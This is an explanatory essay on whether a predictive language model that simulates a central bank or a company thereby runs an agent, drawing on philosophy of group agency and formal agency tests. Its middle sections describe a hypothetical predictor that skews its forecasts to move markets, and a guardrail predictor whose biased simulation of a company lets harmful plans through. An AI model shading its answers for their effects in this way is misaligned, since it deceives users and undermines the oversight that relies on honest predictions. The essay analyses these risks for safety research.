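# Does a predictive model that simulates a government or company contain an agent?

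## What is being asked, and the ideas it needs

A predictive model, or predictor, is a computer system that developers train to assign probabilities to text or events, given some context. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, start out as predictive models of text. Much of that text is about institutions such as governments, central banks, political parties and companies, which are organised collectives with offices, rules and a way of reaching decisions. Knowing an institution's aims helps greatly in predicting what it will do next, so a model that predicts it well must somehow take those aims into account. Some researchers think the model therefore ends up running an agent, meaning something that itself pursues the aims. Others think the model only plays a role, or that it infers the aims as it would any other fact.

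Suppose someone asks a model in late September 2026 what the US Federal Reserve will do to interest rates next month. On September 16, the Fed's rate-setting committee voted 12–0 to raise its target range by a quarter of a point, to 3.75–4.00 percent (EconoTimes, *Fed Decision Nears as Markets Price a Hold and December Hike*, 2026). Inflation was above the Fed's 2 percent goal, and the next decision was due on October 28. A sensible answer would put some probability on a cut, some on a rise and most on no change. Markets also expected no change by the morning of the decision (ABC News, *Federal Reserve set to issue interest rate decision as midterm elections loom*, 2026). Economists already build such forecasters. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) uses a language model to stand in for each member of the committee.

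We can tell little from the answer alone about how the model arrived at it. The model may have matched the situation to earlier meetings, or worked out what the committee stood to gain by waiting. More worryingly, it may have chosen its numbers partly for how traders would react to them.

### How a model learns to predict an institution

A language model is a conditional distribution p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}). It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of an existing document and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If a Fed statement continues with "raise" and the model had given "raise" a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36. If the model had given it 0.2, the loss would be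 1.61. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss slightly and moves on to the next stretch. Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies, so overconfident predictions increase it.

The documents exist before training starts, and the model's outputs can't change them. People use the model to produce text only after this training, by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding it to the context and running the model again. Most developers also adjust the model to give the answers they prefer, in a further phase called post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that even after post-training, the system works largely by predicting what one character, the Assistant, would say, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

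A model can better predict text by and about institutions if it keeps track of what they want. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has twelve voting members, meets eight times a year and decides by majority. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs* (2025) explains that each meeting ends with a public statement of what the committee decided and its economic reasons. *MiniFed* (2024), which also simulates the committee with language models, lists controlling inflation and maximizing employment among the committee's goals. Suppose a model is partway through a statement that has reported high inflation and solid hiring, and must assign probabilities to the sentence that announces the decision. Stock phrases help a good deal with this, but the same two goals also affect the minutes, the members' speeches and the next day's newspapers, which are all worded differently.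 A single internal variable that represents what the committee wants can lower the model's loss on all of them.

The same goes for an annual report in which a company orders its figures to keep investors calm, or a communiqué whose drafters wanted to hide a quarrel. In such documents, the institution's aims influence even the sentences that announce no decision.

Even when a model predicts text by a single author, the author's institution is still part of the problem. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that a large language model simulates more than one writer at a time. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a capable model has to represent those too, with the nearest in most detail. For example, a Fed governor's speech is hard to predict without some understanding of the committee the governor sits on.

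### Simulator and simulacrum

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling such models simulators, and Marks and colleagues count janus among the forerunners of their account. The simulator is the rule, learned in training, that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. A simulacrum is what appears when a program applies the rule repeatedly, such as a physicist in a story, two people quarrelling, or a storm. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both a cat and a stone but share none of the cat's interests. The same model can continue a Fed statement in favour of higher interest rates and then a trade union's leaflet against them.

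From this, janus concluded that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. The simulated agent's goals are separate from the predictor's objective. Hubinger and colleagues judge this thesis to be basically right.

Most discussion of simulacra concerns characters, but janus used the word as broadly as "thing", so a simulacrum can be a person, part of a person, or two people together. Some things deserve a name because naming them helps to explain and predict what happens. One of janus's examples is capitalism, which can appear in many different simulated histories. A central bank plainly qualifies by that standard, but this is not enough to make it a group agent, which is a collective with beliefs and aims that cannot be worked out by looking at its members one by one. Many studies that forecast the Fed's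 decisions treat it as a single decision-maker, but they may do so only for convenience.

The account describes the text that grows as the rule runs. It doesn't describe what happens inside the model while it computes a single token, though readers can easily assume it does. A model could produce a convincing simulated committee without containing, at any moment, anything that works like a committee. Critics have complained that the word "simulator" suggests otherwise.

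*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. It also claims that these representations then shape the model's output, much as a writer's state of mind shapes the writing.

Andreas illustrates both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia written by a committee. A third of the committee believe one set of propositions, A. Another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no mark of authorship, and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31 percent fitted a type A author, 33 percent fitted type B, and 36 percent fitted only the third type.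 A simple linear model recovered the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, 89 percent of its output consisted of A propositions. The network as a whole had no coherent set of beliefs, but it encoded the type of author, and that information controlled what it produced next.

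This is good evidence that a predictor can infer an author's beliefs, but it has two gaps when applied to the Fed. First, the committee in the example never writes anything jointly, whereas a Fed statement is one text with twelve votes behind it. Andreas does not extend the result to institutions. Second, the imaginary authors don't pursue any goals. To continue an A article, the network only has to pick more sentences from list A, which takes no planning.

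### Three ways for a goal to be present

Andreas models text as the product of an agent with beliefs B and desires D. The agent forms an intention I with probability p(I | B, D), then produces an utterance U with probability p(U | I). The training data contain only the utterances. A predictor can predict them well in different ways, and a "goal" can be present in the predictor in different senses. The rest of this report depends on distinguishing these senses.

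A represented goal, which corresponds to D, is a variable in the predictor that stands for what the institution wants and serves as evidence about what it will do. In the Fed case, it might be a quantity that is high when the committee is "hawkish", meaning more worried about inflation than unemployment. When that quantity is high and prices are rising fast, the model gives a higher probability to a rate rise. It can do this without calculating what a rise would achieve. Andreas cites an experiment by Stephanie Lin and colleagues in which a described aim had this sort of influence. Models answered trick questions truthfully about 38 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt, and 58 percent of the time when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith who wanted to tell the truth.

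Simulated goal pursuit is computation that compares the institution's options by how well they serve its goal, in order to predict which it will choose. This is the step from B and D to I. For each option a (cut, hold or raise) the predictor would estimate where inflation and employment will end up, and give the result a score U(a) by the committee's standards. It could then turn the scores into a forecast with a formula such as

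P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·U(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b, and β measures how reliably the committee picks the option it ranks highest. With scores of 0 for a cut, 1 for a rise and 2 for a hold, β = 1 gives a 67 percent chance of a hold, and β = 2 gives 87 percent. The numbers are invented, and no one need suppose that a neural network uses this exact formula. The point is that the predictor has now done some of the committee's own work, searching among policies for the one that best serves the committee's ends.

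Representing a goal does not guarantee the ability to plan how to reach it. Andreas notes that standard planning algorithms search through branching possibilities for as long as they need, while a language model performs a fixed number of steps for each token and cannot in general imitate such a search. Letting the model write out intermediate steps allows it to do more computation but uses up space in its context.

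A predictor has a goal of its own if it tends to choose outputs for their effects on the world rather than their accuracy. The options it compares are its own possible answers, not the Fed's possible policies. Suppose the calculation above gives a 67 percent chance that the Fed holds rates. A predictor with a goal of its own might report 40 percent instead, because it expects traders who read that to push up borrowing costs and so slow inflation. Its goal might match the Fed's, conflict with it, or have nothing to do with monetary policy. An honest forecast can also move markets, but the predictor has a goal of its own only if the expected effect helped determine its answer.

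*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction as this last one, between honestly predicting what agents do and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. Marks and colleagues offer two pictures of it. In one, the language model is a "shoggoth" (a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction) that plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons of its own. In the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. The Assistant can have goals in either picture.

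These distinctions are harder to draw in a working model than in theory. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural tests depend on contestable definitions of "goal" and "agent", while methods that look inside a model assume that its internal states contain goals in a form researchers can read. A forecast of a 67 percent chance of a hold could come from a represented goal alone, from simulated goal pursuit, or from a predictor with its own aims, which accuracy happened to serve best that day.

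### The two questions

The question whether a simulated institution is an agent inside the model runs together two issues that can have different answers.

One question is whether accurate prediction requires simulated goal pursuit. To predict a routine Fed meeting, a representation of the committee's goal and a long record of its past decisions may well be enough. It is less obvious that they would be enough if the committee faced a kind of crisis it had never met, with tools it had never used. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach sufficiently varied, many-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model must become more accurate as the goals grow longer. The theorem does not settle whether a competent predictor of agents must contain an agent.

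The other issue is whether simulated goal pursuit, where it occurs, can lead to steering or give the predictor a goal of its own. Steering means that a simulated institution's aims change the predictor's outputs beyond what an accurate forecast of that institution would contain. Central banks are a good test case because much of their power comes from managing what people expect. If a user asks for the Fed's next statement and the model writes stern words about inflation, the output is accurate, since the Fed does write such things. But suppose the user then asks for the model's own best estimate of inflation, and the estimate leans towards what the Fed would like the public to believe. The Fed's aims would then be influencing an answer that was supposed to be about the world. This could happen in one conversation and not in the next, whereas a predictor with a goal of its own would have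 that goal whichever institution it was simulating.

Even if prediction doesn't require simulated goal pursuit, the worry about steering remains, because training might produce such computation when it is useful, even where something simpler would do. Conversely, a model might have to reason through the Fed's options at every meeting, yet the Fed's preferences might affect only its forecast of the Fed. Hubinger and colleagues come close to this difficulty in an aside. They define a pure predictor as a model that makes each output the best prediction available and never takes actions to make later predictions easier, unless it is predicting an agent that would do so.

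That exception matters in practice to people who want powerful AI without agency. The best-known such proposal is Scientist AI, a design for a predictor that explains the world and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it, and the research organisation LawZero is developing it. Bengio and colleagues expect their predictor to model other agents' planning and deception, and they count the results as predictions about the world. They also want it to serve as a guardrail that estimates the chance that a proposed action will do harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. If a company proposed the action, and the predictor had to simulate that company to judge the consequences, even a slight bias towards the company's interests could let a harmful plan through. Bengio and colleagues list several possible sources of such errors, including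 an optimizer that emerges inside the network and a predictor that explains its data by positing a hidden strategic actor. Their case for safety therefore allows the predictor to simulate goal pursuit, but requires dangerous patterns of error, whatever produces them, to be very rare among the predictors that training yields.

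## Whether an institution is an agent over and above its members

A model cannot reproduce the Fed's agency if the Fed has none. The twelve people who vote on interest rates have beliefs and aims, and a detailed enough simulation of their meeting might contain twelve simulated agents. Philosophers disagree about whether the committee itself is a thirteenth agent. Newspaper reports of what the Fed wants or fears don't settle the question, because newspapers also describe the bond market as wanting things.

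### The case for group agents

The best-known defence of group agents is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They define an agent functionally, by what it does rather than what it is made of. As Moen restates the definition in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), an agent has beliefs about what its environment is like (representational states), desires about how things should be (motivational states), and the capacity to intervene in its environment to satisfy those desires. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) adds that List and Pettit treat these conditions as jointly sufficient, so an agent doesn't need a brain. They think companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can all be agents.

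A central bank seems to meet the conditions easily. Its forecasts describe the economy, its inflation target sets out how the economy should be, and its control of short-term interest rates lets it try to close the gap. It is harder to show that these states belong to the bank and not only to its members. If a founder dictates every decision a company makes, the company's attitudes are just the founder's. Moen explains in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019) that defenders of group agents don't count such a company as one, nor any group that always adopts the majority's opinion. Pettit also accepts that talk of what the bond market or the electorate wants is sometimes only a metaphor.

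List and Pettit therefore need cases in which a well-run group cannot simply copy its members, and they find them in the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager first described a version of it in courts with several judges. Mongin (2018) recounts in *Judgment Aggregation* how Pettit then extended it to any group that has to judge both a conclusion and the reasons for it.

Suppose a central bank's three-member committee must raise interest rates if and only if two claims are true. The first, P, is that inflation will stay above target unless rates rise. The second, Q, is that employers can bear a rate rise without mass layoffs.

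| | P | Q | P and Q (raise rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Member B | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Member C | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The three majority opinions are inconsistent with one another, even though each member's own views are consistent. If the bank published all three, it would endorse both reasons for a rise while denying what follows from them.

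The committee could use a premise-based procedure, in which the members vote on P and on Q and the bank draws the conclusion. The bank would then raise rates, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. Or the committee could use a conclusion-based procedure and vote only on whether to raise rates. Rates would stay where they are, but the bank could not explain the decision by rejecting P or Q, because most members accept each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a courtroom version, in which the choice of procedure determines whether the same judges find the defendant liable.

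Suppose a predictor simulates all three members perfectly and forecasts the bank's decision from the majority's view on whether rates should rise. Two of the simulated members say no, so it forecasts no change. If the bank uses the premise-based procedure, the forecast is wrong even though the simulations are perfect.

The error can be fairly common. Suppose each of three members accepts P and Q with probability 0.6 each, all independently. A majority then accepts each claim with probability 0.648, so a premise-based committee raises rates 42 percent of the time. A given member accepts both claims with probability 0.36, so a majority favours raising rates only 30 percent of the time. Polling the members on the conclusion would therefore give the wrong forecast at about one meeting in eight.

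The Fed votes directly on the interest rate, so a simulation that polls its members, like Kazinnik and Sinclair's, suits the Fed better than it would suit a court or a party bound to a programme. But the Fed also publishes its reasons, and a majority may accept each reason without a majority supporting the decision.

A different voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it must accept any consistent set of opinions, give every member equal weight, and settle each proposition in the same way, by the votes on that proposition alone. To be consistent, a group must sometimes depart from what its members think, and List and Pettit conclude that it has a "surprising degree of autonomy". But they don't think a group contains anything besides its members and the way they are organised. List's *Group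 agency and social ontology* describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations.

Pettit also thinks that groups can reach consistency by discussion, when members see that their votes conflict and change some of them for the sake of the whole. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen describes such members as taking up the organisation's point of view in place of their own. If that is right, even a predictor that simulates only individuals has to represent the organisation's point of view, because the members reason from it.

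The dilemma still proves less than List and Pettit want. A model could predict the three-member committee's decision by computing each simulated member's judgments about P and Q and then applying the bank's rule. The calculation would have to include that rule, but it wouldn't require a mind that belongs to the bank.

### Only persons have aims

Individualists have to explain sentences such as "The Federal Reserve believes that interest rates ought to remain low," an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*. Some read the sentence as a useful metaphor. Anthony Quinton read such sentences as shorthand for what most of the members believe.

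Quinton's version is too simple. To illustrate an objection by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a company whose dress code committee and telephone committee have the same members. Every member thinks spandex is unsuitable for the office and knows that the others agree. The dress code committee may hold that view, but the telephone committee has no view on clothing. Conversely, politicians under pressure from voters sometimes pass a ban that none of them personally supports.

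Moen's version of the objection is better. Moen accepts that a group's judgments can differ from its members' judgments and denies only that the group controls its own judgments. People choose the procedure, decide which propositions come to a vote, and can vote dishonestly. Moen also appeals to a principle of parsimony, which Dennett proposed and List and Pettit accept: we should attribute no more mentality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. If the members' beliefs and desires already explain the outcome, we don't need to attribute a mind to the group as well.

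Moen's main example is a political party with three members and a premise-based procedure. They vote on whether greenhouse gases cause global warming, on whether the party should support emission cuts if they do, and on whether it should support cuts. The evidence for the first claim is overwhelming, and all three members believe it. But two of them reject the second claim and care most about keeping the party from supporting cuts, so to be safe they also vote against the first. The party then officially denies a claim that all its members believe. An observer who knew the members' motives would have predicted this denial, while one who treated the party as a rational believer with good evidence would have predicted the opposite.

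List and Pettit recognize that members may vote strategically, so they look for rules under which members do best by voting honestly. Their conditions for such rules rarely hold when the propositions are logically connected. When no such rule is available, they hope to persuade members to care more about the reasons and less about the outcome, though they admit this is hard. Moen replies that a theory meant to explain real groups can't rely on unusually well-behaved members.

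Another possible reply is that Moen's observer fails because of the particular aim the observer ascribes to the party. If the observer had instead assumed that the party wants to avoid climate policy and denies whatever would commit it to one, the observer could have predicted the vote without mentioning any member. Moen allows that group agency can be a useful "theoretical fiction". Scholars of international relations, for example, model one country's wish to cut defence spending as depending on its beliefs about whether a rival will cut too.

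Training a predictor rewards any internal variable that improves its forecasts, whether or not the variable stands for something real. Moen and List could build the same forecasting model of the Fed, with a variable for what the committee wants, and disagree only about whether that variable stands for one agent or summarises twelve.

Defenders of group agents also argue from responsibility, since people hold tobacco companies literally responsible for what they did. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, replies that this argument is merely pragmatic or habitual, as are the arguments from parsimony and from the dependence of group facts on individual ones. Spiegel prefers to speak of interdependent individuals whose behaviour is synchronised. Spiegel seems right about responsibility, since it could be convenient to hold companies legally liable whether or not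 they had intentions.

### The intentional stance

Interpretivists think the debate over whether a group is an agent should start with what an observer gains by treating it as one, rather than with what the group really contains. Their view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards a chess computer means assuming that it is rational, knows the rules and wants to win, and predicting from this that it will make a good move. Predicting the move from the computer's circuits would be hopelessly slow. On this view, if the intentional stance gives predictions that no other method can match, the computer has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

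In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, Tollefsen (2002) argues that certain groups are literally intentional agents and that social scientists have good reason to explain events at the group level. Her best argument is that groups should be held to the same standard as individuals. We attribute beliefs to our neighbours without examining their brains, and we can likewise predict how Ford will respond to higher petrol prices while ignoring what its individual managers do. If predictive success is enough to justify attributing beliefs to a neighbour, it should be enough for Ford.

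The usual objection is that this makes agents too easy to find. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, points out that we could roughly predict humanity's behaviour by supposing that it intends to raise the global temperature, though humanity is not an agent. List and Pettit, who also rely on Dennett, answer by requiring that a group's attitudes be consistent, track the facts and lead to appropriate action. Humanity fails this test because it also closes coal plants, which is inconsistent with intending to raise the temperature. Tollefsen adds that an agent must produce language that others can interpret. Central banks and companies easily meet that requirement, and so does a simulated institution, since it exists entirely in text.

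Strohmaier prefers a stricter functionalism, on which a group has a belief or intention only if some internal state plays the right causal role. To argue for this, Strohmaier imagines two university committees with the same members, each able to dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. The members agree to let a coin toss decide whether each committee intends to end itself or to end the other. Either way, both committees cease to exist. The members know which committee intended what, but nothing the committees did, or could still do, would reveal it to an outside observer. An interpretivist could say that there is no fact of the matter about what each committee intended. Strohmaier replies that there is one, because the members saw how the coin fell.

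This case is contrived and concerns which of two groups had an intention, so it gives little reason to doubt that an ordinary company has intentions. But it does show that a group's internal process can settle something that its outward behaviour leaves open. *Explaining collective agency* (2025), a defence of interpretivism, concedes much of this and argues that the members' beliefs and intentions should be the main evidence for the group's.

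### Two formal tests

Researchers in AI have turned both ideas, predictive success and internal responsiveness to reasons, into tests. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, formalise the intentional stance. They describe a system either as a device, which is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which is a goal plus the assumption that the system pursues it fairly well. An observer starts with even odds between the two and updates on the system's behaviour:

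P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_agent is the probability of the system's behavior under the agent descriptions, averaged over many possible goals. M_device is the corresponding probability under the device descriptions.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The device descriptions were rules that chose the next move from the last move and whatever was directly ahead, with about 10^14 possible fixed rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions gave its path a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than the agent descriptions did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions gave its path a probability over 900 times higher. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was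 36 steps away.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent descriptions did much better than the device descriptions if they allowed goals to change, but worse if they did not. Orseau and colleagues did not apply the test to institutions, but a government's aims may change after an election, and an observer who assumed one fixed aim could mistake the government for a device.

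The same formula would work on a central bank's record of decisions. The device description could be a fixed rule that takes the latest inflation and unemployment figures and returns a cut, a hold or a rise. It could also be organisational routine, one of Graham Allison's three models of how governments decide. The agent description could be that the bank picks whatever it expects to bring inflation closest to target. Suppose that over 40 meetings, or five years, the device description gives the actual decisions a geometric average probability of 0.70 and the agent description gives them 0.75. The odds are then (0.75/0.70)^40, or about 16 to 1, in favour of an agent.

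That verdict depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge. An observer with a better fixed rule might have reached the opposite conclusion from the same 40 meetings. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The test also doesn't show how the system works inside. One of their examples is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. It is entirely reactive, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its internal numbers.

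The method bears directly on predictive models because the observer program simulated the pursuit of four goals, none of which it had itself. To measure how well "it wants the magenta balloon" fitted a path, the program first had to work out the best move towards that balloon from every position. It then did the same for the other three balloons.

The second test comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. One of the paper's examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The firm would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

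Kenton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse that can go left or right. A quarter of the time, it slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30 percent of the time. A mouse that knows about the change will switch to the left. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments like this reveal which variables in a system are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

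If higher interest rates began to push inflation up, and the Fed's committee knew it, the committee would presumably stop raising rates to fight inflation, so it passes the test. A law that raises pensions in line with prices would fail, because its formula would keep running even if the increases drove prices up. But the legislature would probably amend the law, so the legislature and the law together would pass. Kenton and colleagues likewise count a thermostat as an agent only if we include the designers, who would have built it differently. Similarly, they count the process that trains an AI system by reward as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

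The Fed's success doesn't settle whether it is an agent over and above its members. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail in a model can affect whether the test finds agents. Their example is a learning system in which a critic estimates how good each action would be and an actor chooses actions based on those estimates. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser one contains a single agent, and they regard both models as accurate. We could likewise model the Fed as twelve voters or as one committee, and find agents either way. Their method also merges agents that share exactly the same goal, which they treat as a flaw to fix. It would therefore turn twelve voters who cared only about the Fed's official mandate into a single agent.

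*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also criticises the causal test, which can give opposite verdicts on two versions of essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the modeller draws certain variables separately. The paper proposes a continuous measure instead of a yes or no, based on how accurately we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal. This seems to suit institutions better, since a ministry may pursue its official purpose in some decisions and follow habit in others.

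### What a simulation would have to reproduce

List and Pettit wrote about real organisations, but their definition extends naturally to simulated ones because it doesn't specify what an agent must be made of. People who think agency carries over into a simulation can therefore use this definition. To count as an agent, a simulated central bank would need states that function as the bank's beliefs and aims, and something to act on. It can't set real interest rates, but it can act on a simulated economy, if the predictor represents one, or on whoever reads the output. LawZero's definition of agency also includes the means to act.

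On this account, how the predictor simulates the committee also matters. If it represents the members, their votes and the procedure that combines them, it may reproduce whatever makes the real committee an agent. If it has only one variable for how hawkish the committee is, it contains a represented goal and perhaps nothing more.

If the individualists are right, the Fed's committee is not an agent in addition to its twelve members, and a variable for what the Fed wants is just a convenient summary. But a predictor might still simulate twelve members who each want the public to expect low inflation. Their aims could bias its other answers as much as the committee's would, so the worry about steering remains.

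A simulated institution qualifies as an agent most easily under interpretivism. If we can best predict what a simulated central bank will write next by assuming that it wants stable prices, then it is an agent, and a good simulation will nearly always meet that standard because the real bank does. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a case that makes this hard to accept, in which a computer on Mars controls the nerves of a brainless human body by radio so well that the body behaves like an ordinary person. The intentional stance predicts the body's behavior as well as it would an ordinary person's, yet the body is only a puppet. A simulated bank could be a puppet in the same way if the predictor produces the bank's words by a process that contains nothing like the bank's beliefs or aims. A functionalist such as Strohmaier would therefore want to look inside the model before calling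 the simulation an agent.

The causal test can be run on a predictive model in two ways, although Kenton and colleagues do not discuss simulated institutions. To test a simulated committee within its simulated world, an experimenter could state in the prompt that higher interest rates now raise inflation, and see whether the committee stops voting for them. To test whether the predictor has a goal of its own, the experimenter could change what happens to the model's real outputs, for instance by letting traders act on its forecasts, give the model this information, and see whether the forecasts shift by more than is needed to account for the traders' reaction. A model could pass as an agent in the first experiment but not the second if its simulated committee responded to every change in the described economy while its forecasts remained as accurate as it could make them, regardless of who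 used them.

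## The view that simulating an institution well means running an agent

Two arguments support the view that simulating an institution well means running an agent. The functionalist argument is that the Fed is an agent because of its organisation, so anything with the same organisation is also an agent. The computational argument is that a predictor can't reliably forecast a strategic actor in new circumstances without working through the problem the actor faces. Both arguments were originally about human minds, real organisations or simulated persons. Extending them to a central bank simulated by a language model strengthens some of their steps and weakens others.

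### Agency without a brain

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that agency can run on at least three kinds of hardware: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in organisations. List suggests that a company is a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people and procedures instead of chips. The idea draws on Rohit Parikh's term "social software" for voting systems and other procedures that we can understand as computations.

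List believes in group agents because scientists cannot explain what they observe without them, which is the same sort of reason we have for believing in gravity. Unlike the interpretivists, List takes this explanatory success only as evidence that a group has beliefs and aims. A simulated Fed would therefore still need the right internal states to be an agent.

List compares groups with robots, drones and self-driving cars, not with institutions simulated by a predictor. But if the Fed's agency consists in how its forecasts, aims and decisions depend on one another, and the same agency can exist on different kinds of hardware, then a simulation with the same dependencies has that agency too.

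The claim that simulating something well means running an agent seems more convincing for a central bank like the Fed than for a person. A common worry about simulated people is that they might reason as we do but feel nothing. The Fed probably has no feelings for a simulation to leave out, although philosophers debate this. List (2016), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, approaches the question through integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. The Fed also survives the replacement of all its members, so its agency, if it has any, doesn't depend on particular brains. And much of its work is reading and writing documents, which language models learn to imitate.

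List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. If so, a simulation of the firm has less irrational psychology to reproduce than a simulation of a person.

But institutions do contain brains, because, as List points out, group agents are made up of human agents, whereas humans usually only design AI systems and switch them on. The Fed's beliefs about inflation depend on those of its members and staff, who form them by ordinary human thinking. If a simulation includes that thinking, every doubt about simulated persons applies to each simulated member. If it leaves the thinking out and keeps only the votes and the official mandate, it reproduces only part of the organisation. The functionalist argument is therefore stronger for what the institution adds to its members, such as its procedures and official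 aims, but no stronger for the members themselves.

### Block's lookup table

The argument also needs the simulation to share the Fed's organisation, but we can easily check only that it behaves like the Fed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse like a person without being organised like one. Its programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour in which at least one side talks sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth.

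The machine can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking beforehand. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. This rules out only certain processes, such as looking up the answer in a list. Block would still call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

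The same method would work for a central bank. Programmers could list every possible hour-long press conference, with suitable answers from the chair. The resulting machine would sound exactly like a good simulation of the Fed, but it would not forecast inflation or compare policies.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, with a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits per word, speech carries about 17 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times a second. Shieber imagined a store the size of the universe, with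 one bit in every cube about 10^−35 metres across. It would run out of space after 37 seconds of conversation, or 27 seconds if signals also need time to cross the store. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his argument targets a definition of intelligence, which must cover every possible case. This is a fair defence of his conclusion about the concept, but the objection that the machine would be too large succeeds for actual predictors. By Shieber's figures, a table with an entry for every possible preceding text would be larger than the universe once the texts reached about 120 words. A model that handles longer documents it has never seen must be doing something other than looking them up.

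*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion for a different reason. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the process behind it, shows that the machine lacks intelligence. If that is right, a careful enough interviewer should be able to detect an unintelligent simulation of the Fed from its answers alone.

A model that doesn't use a complete table could still work in many unimpressive ways. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about him. Block thinks a hybrid might do as well as most people, because people get bored and misread questions. It might imitate a central bank even better, since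 central banks often repeat themselves.

Block's last example is closer to a real predictor. A robot that looks like you has a computer in its head with a complete description of your psychology. The computer turns each question into a description, deduces what you would reply, and makes the robot say it. Block then replaces the computer with a tiny person who understands only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing how your mind works. When someone asks the robot for your favourite philosopher, the tiny person works out that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it. The robot seems to simulate your thinking without having your thoughts. A predictor that deduces the Fed's decision from a description of how the Fed works might likewise simulate the Fed's thinking without having the Fed's thoughts.

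Block admits that this argument is incomplete and that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. In a note, he accepts that some systems run by a tiny person with a manual would be intelligent. He thinks the system in this argument is not intelligent, because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among ours.

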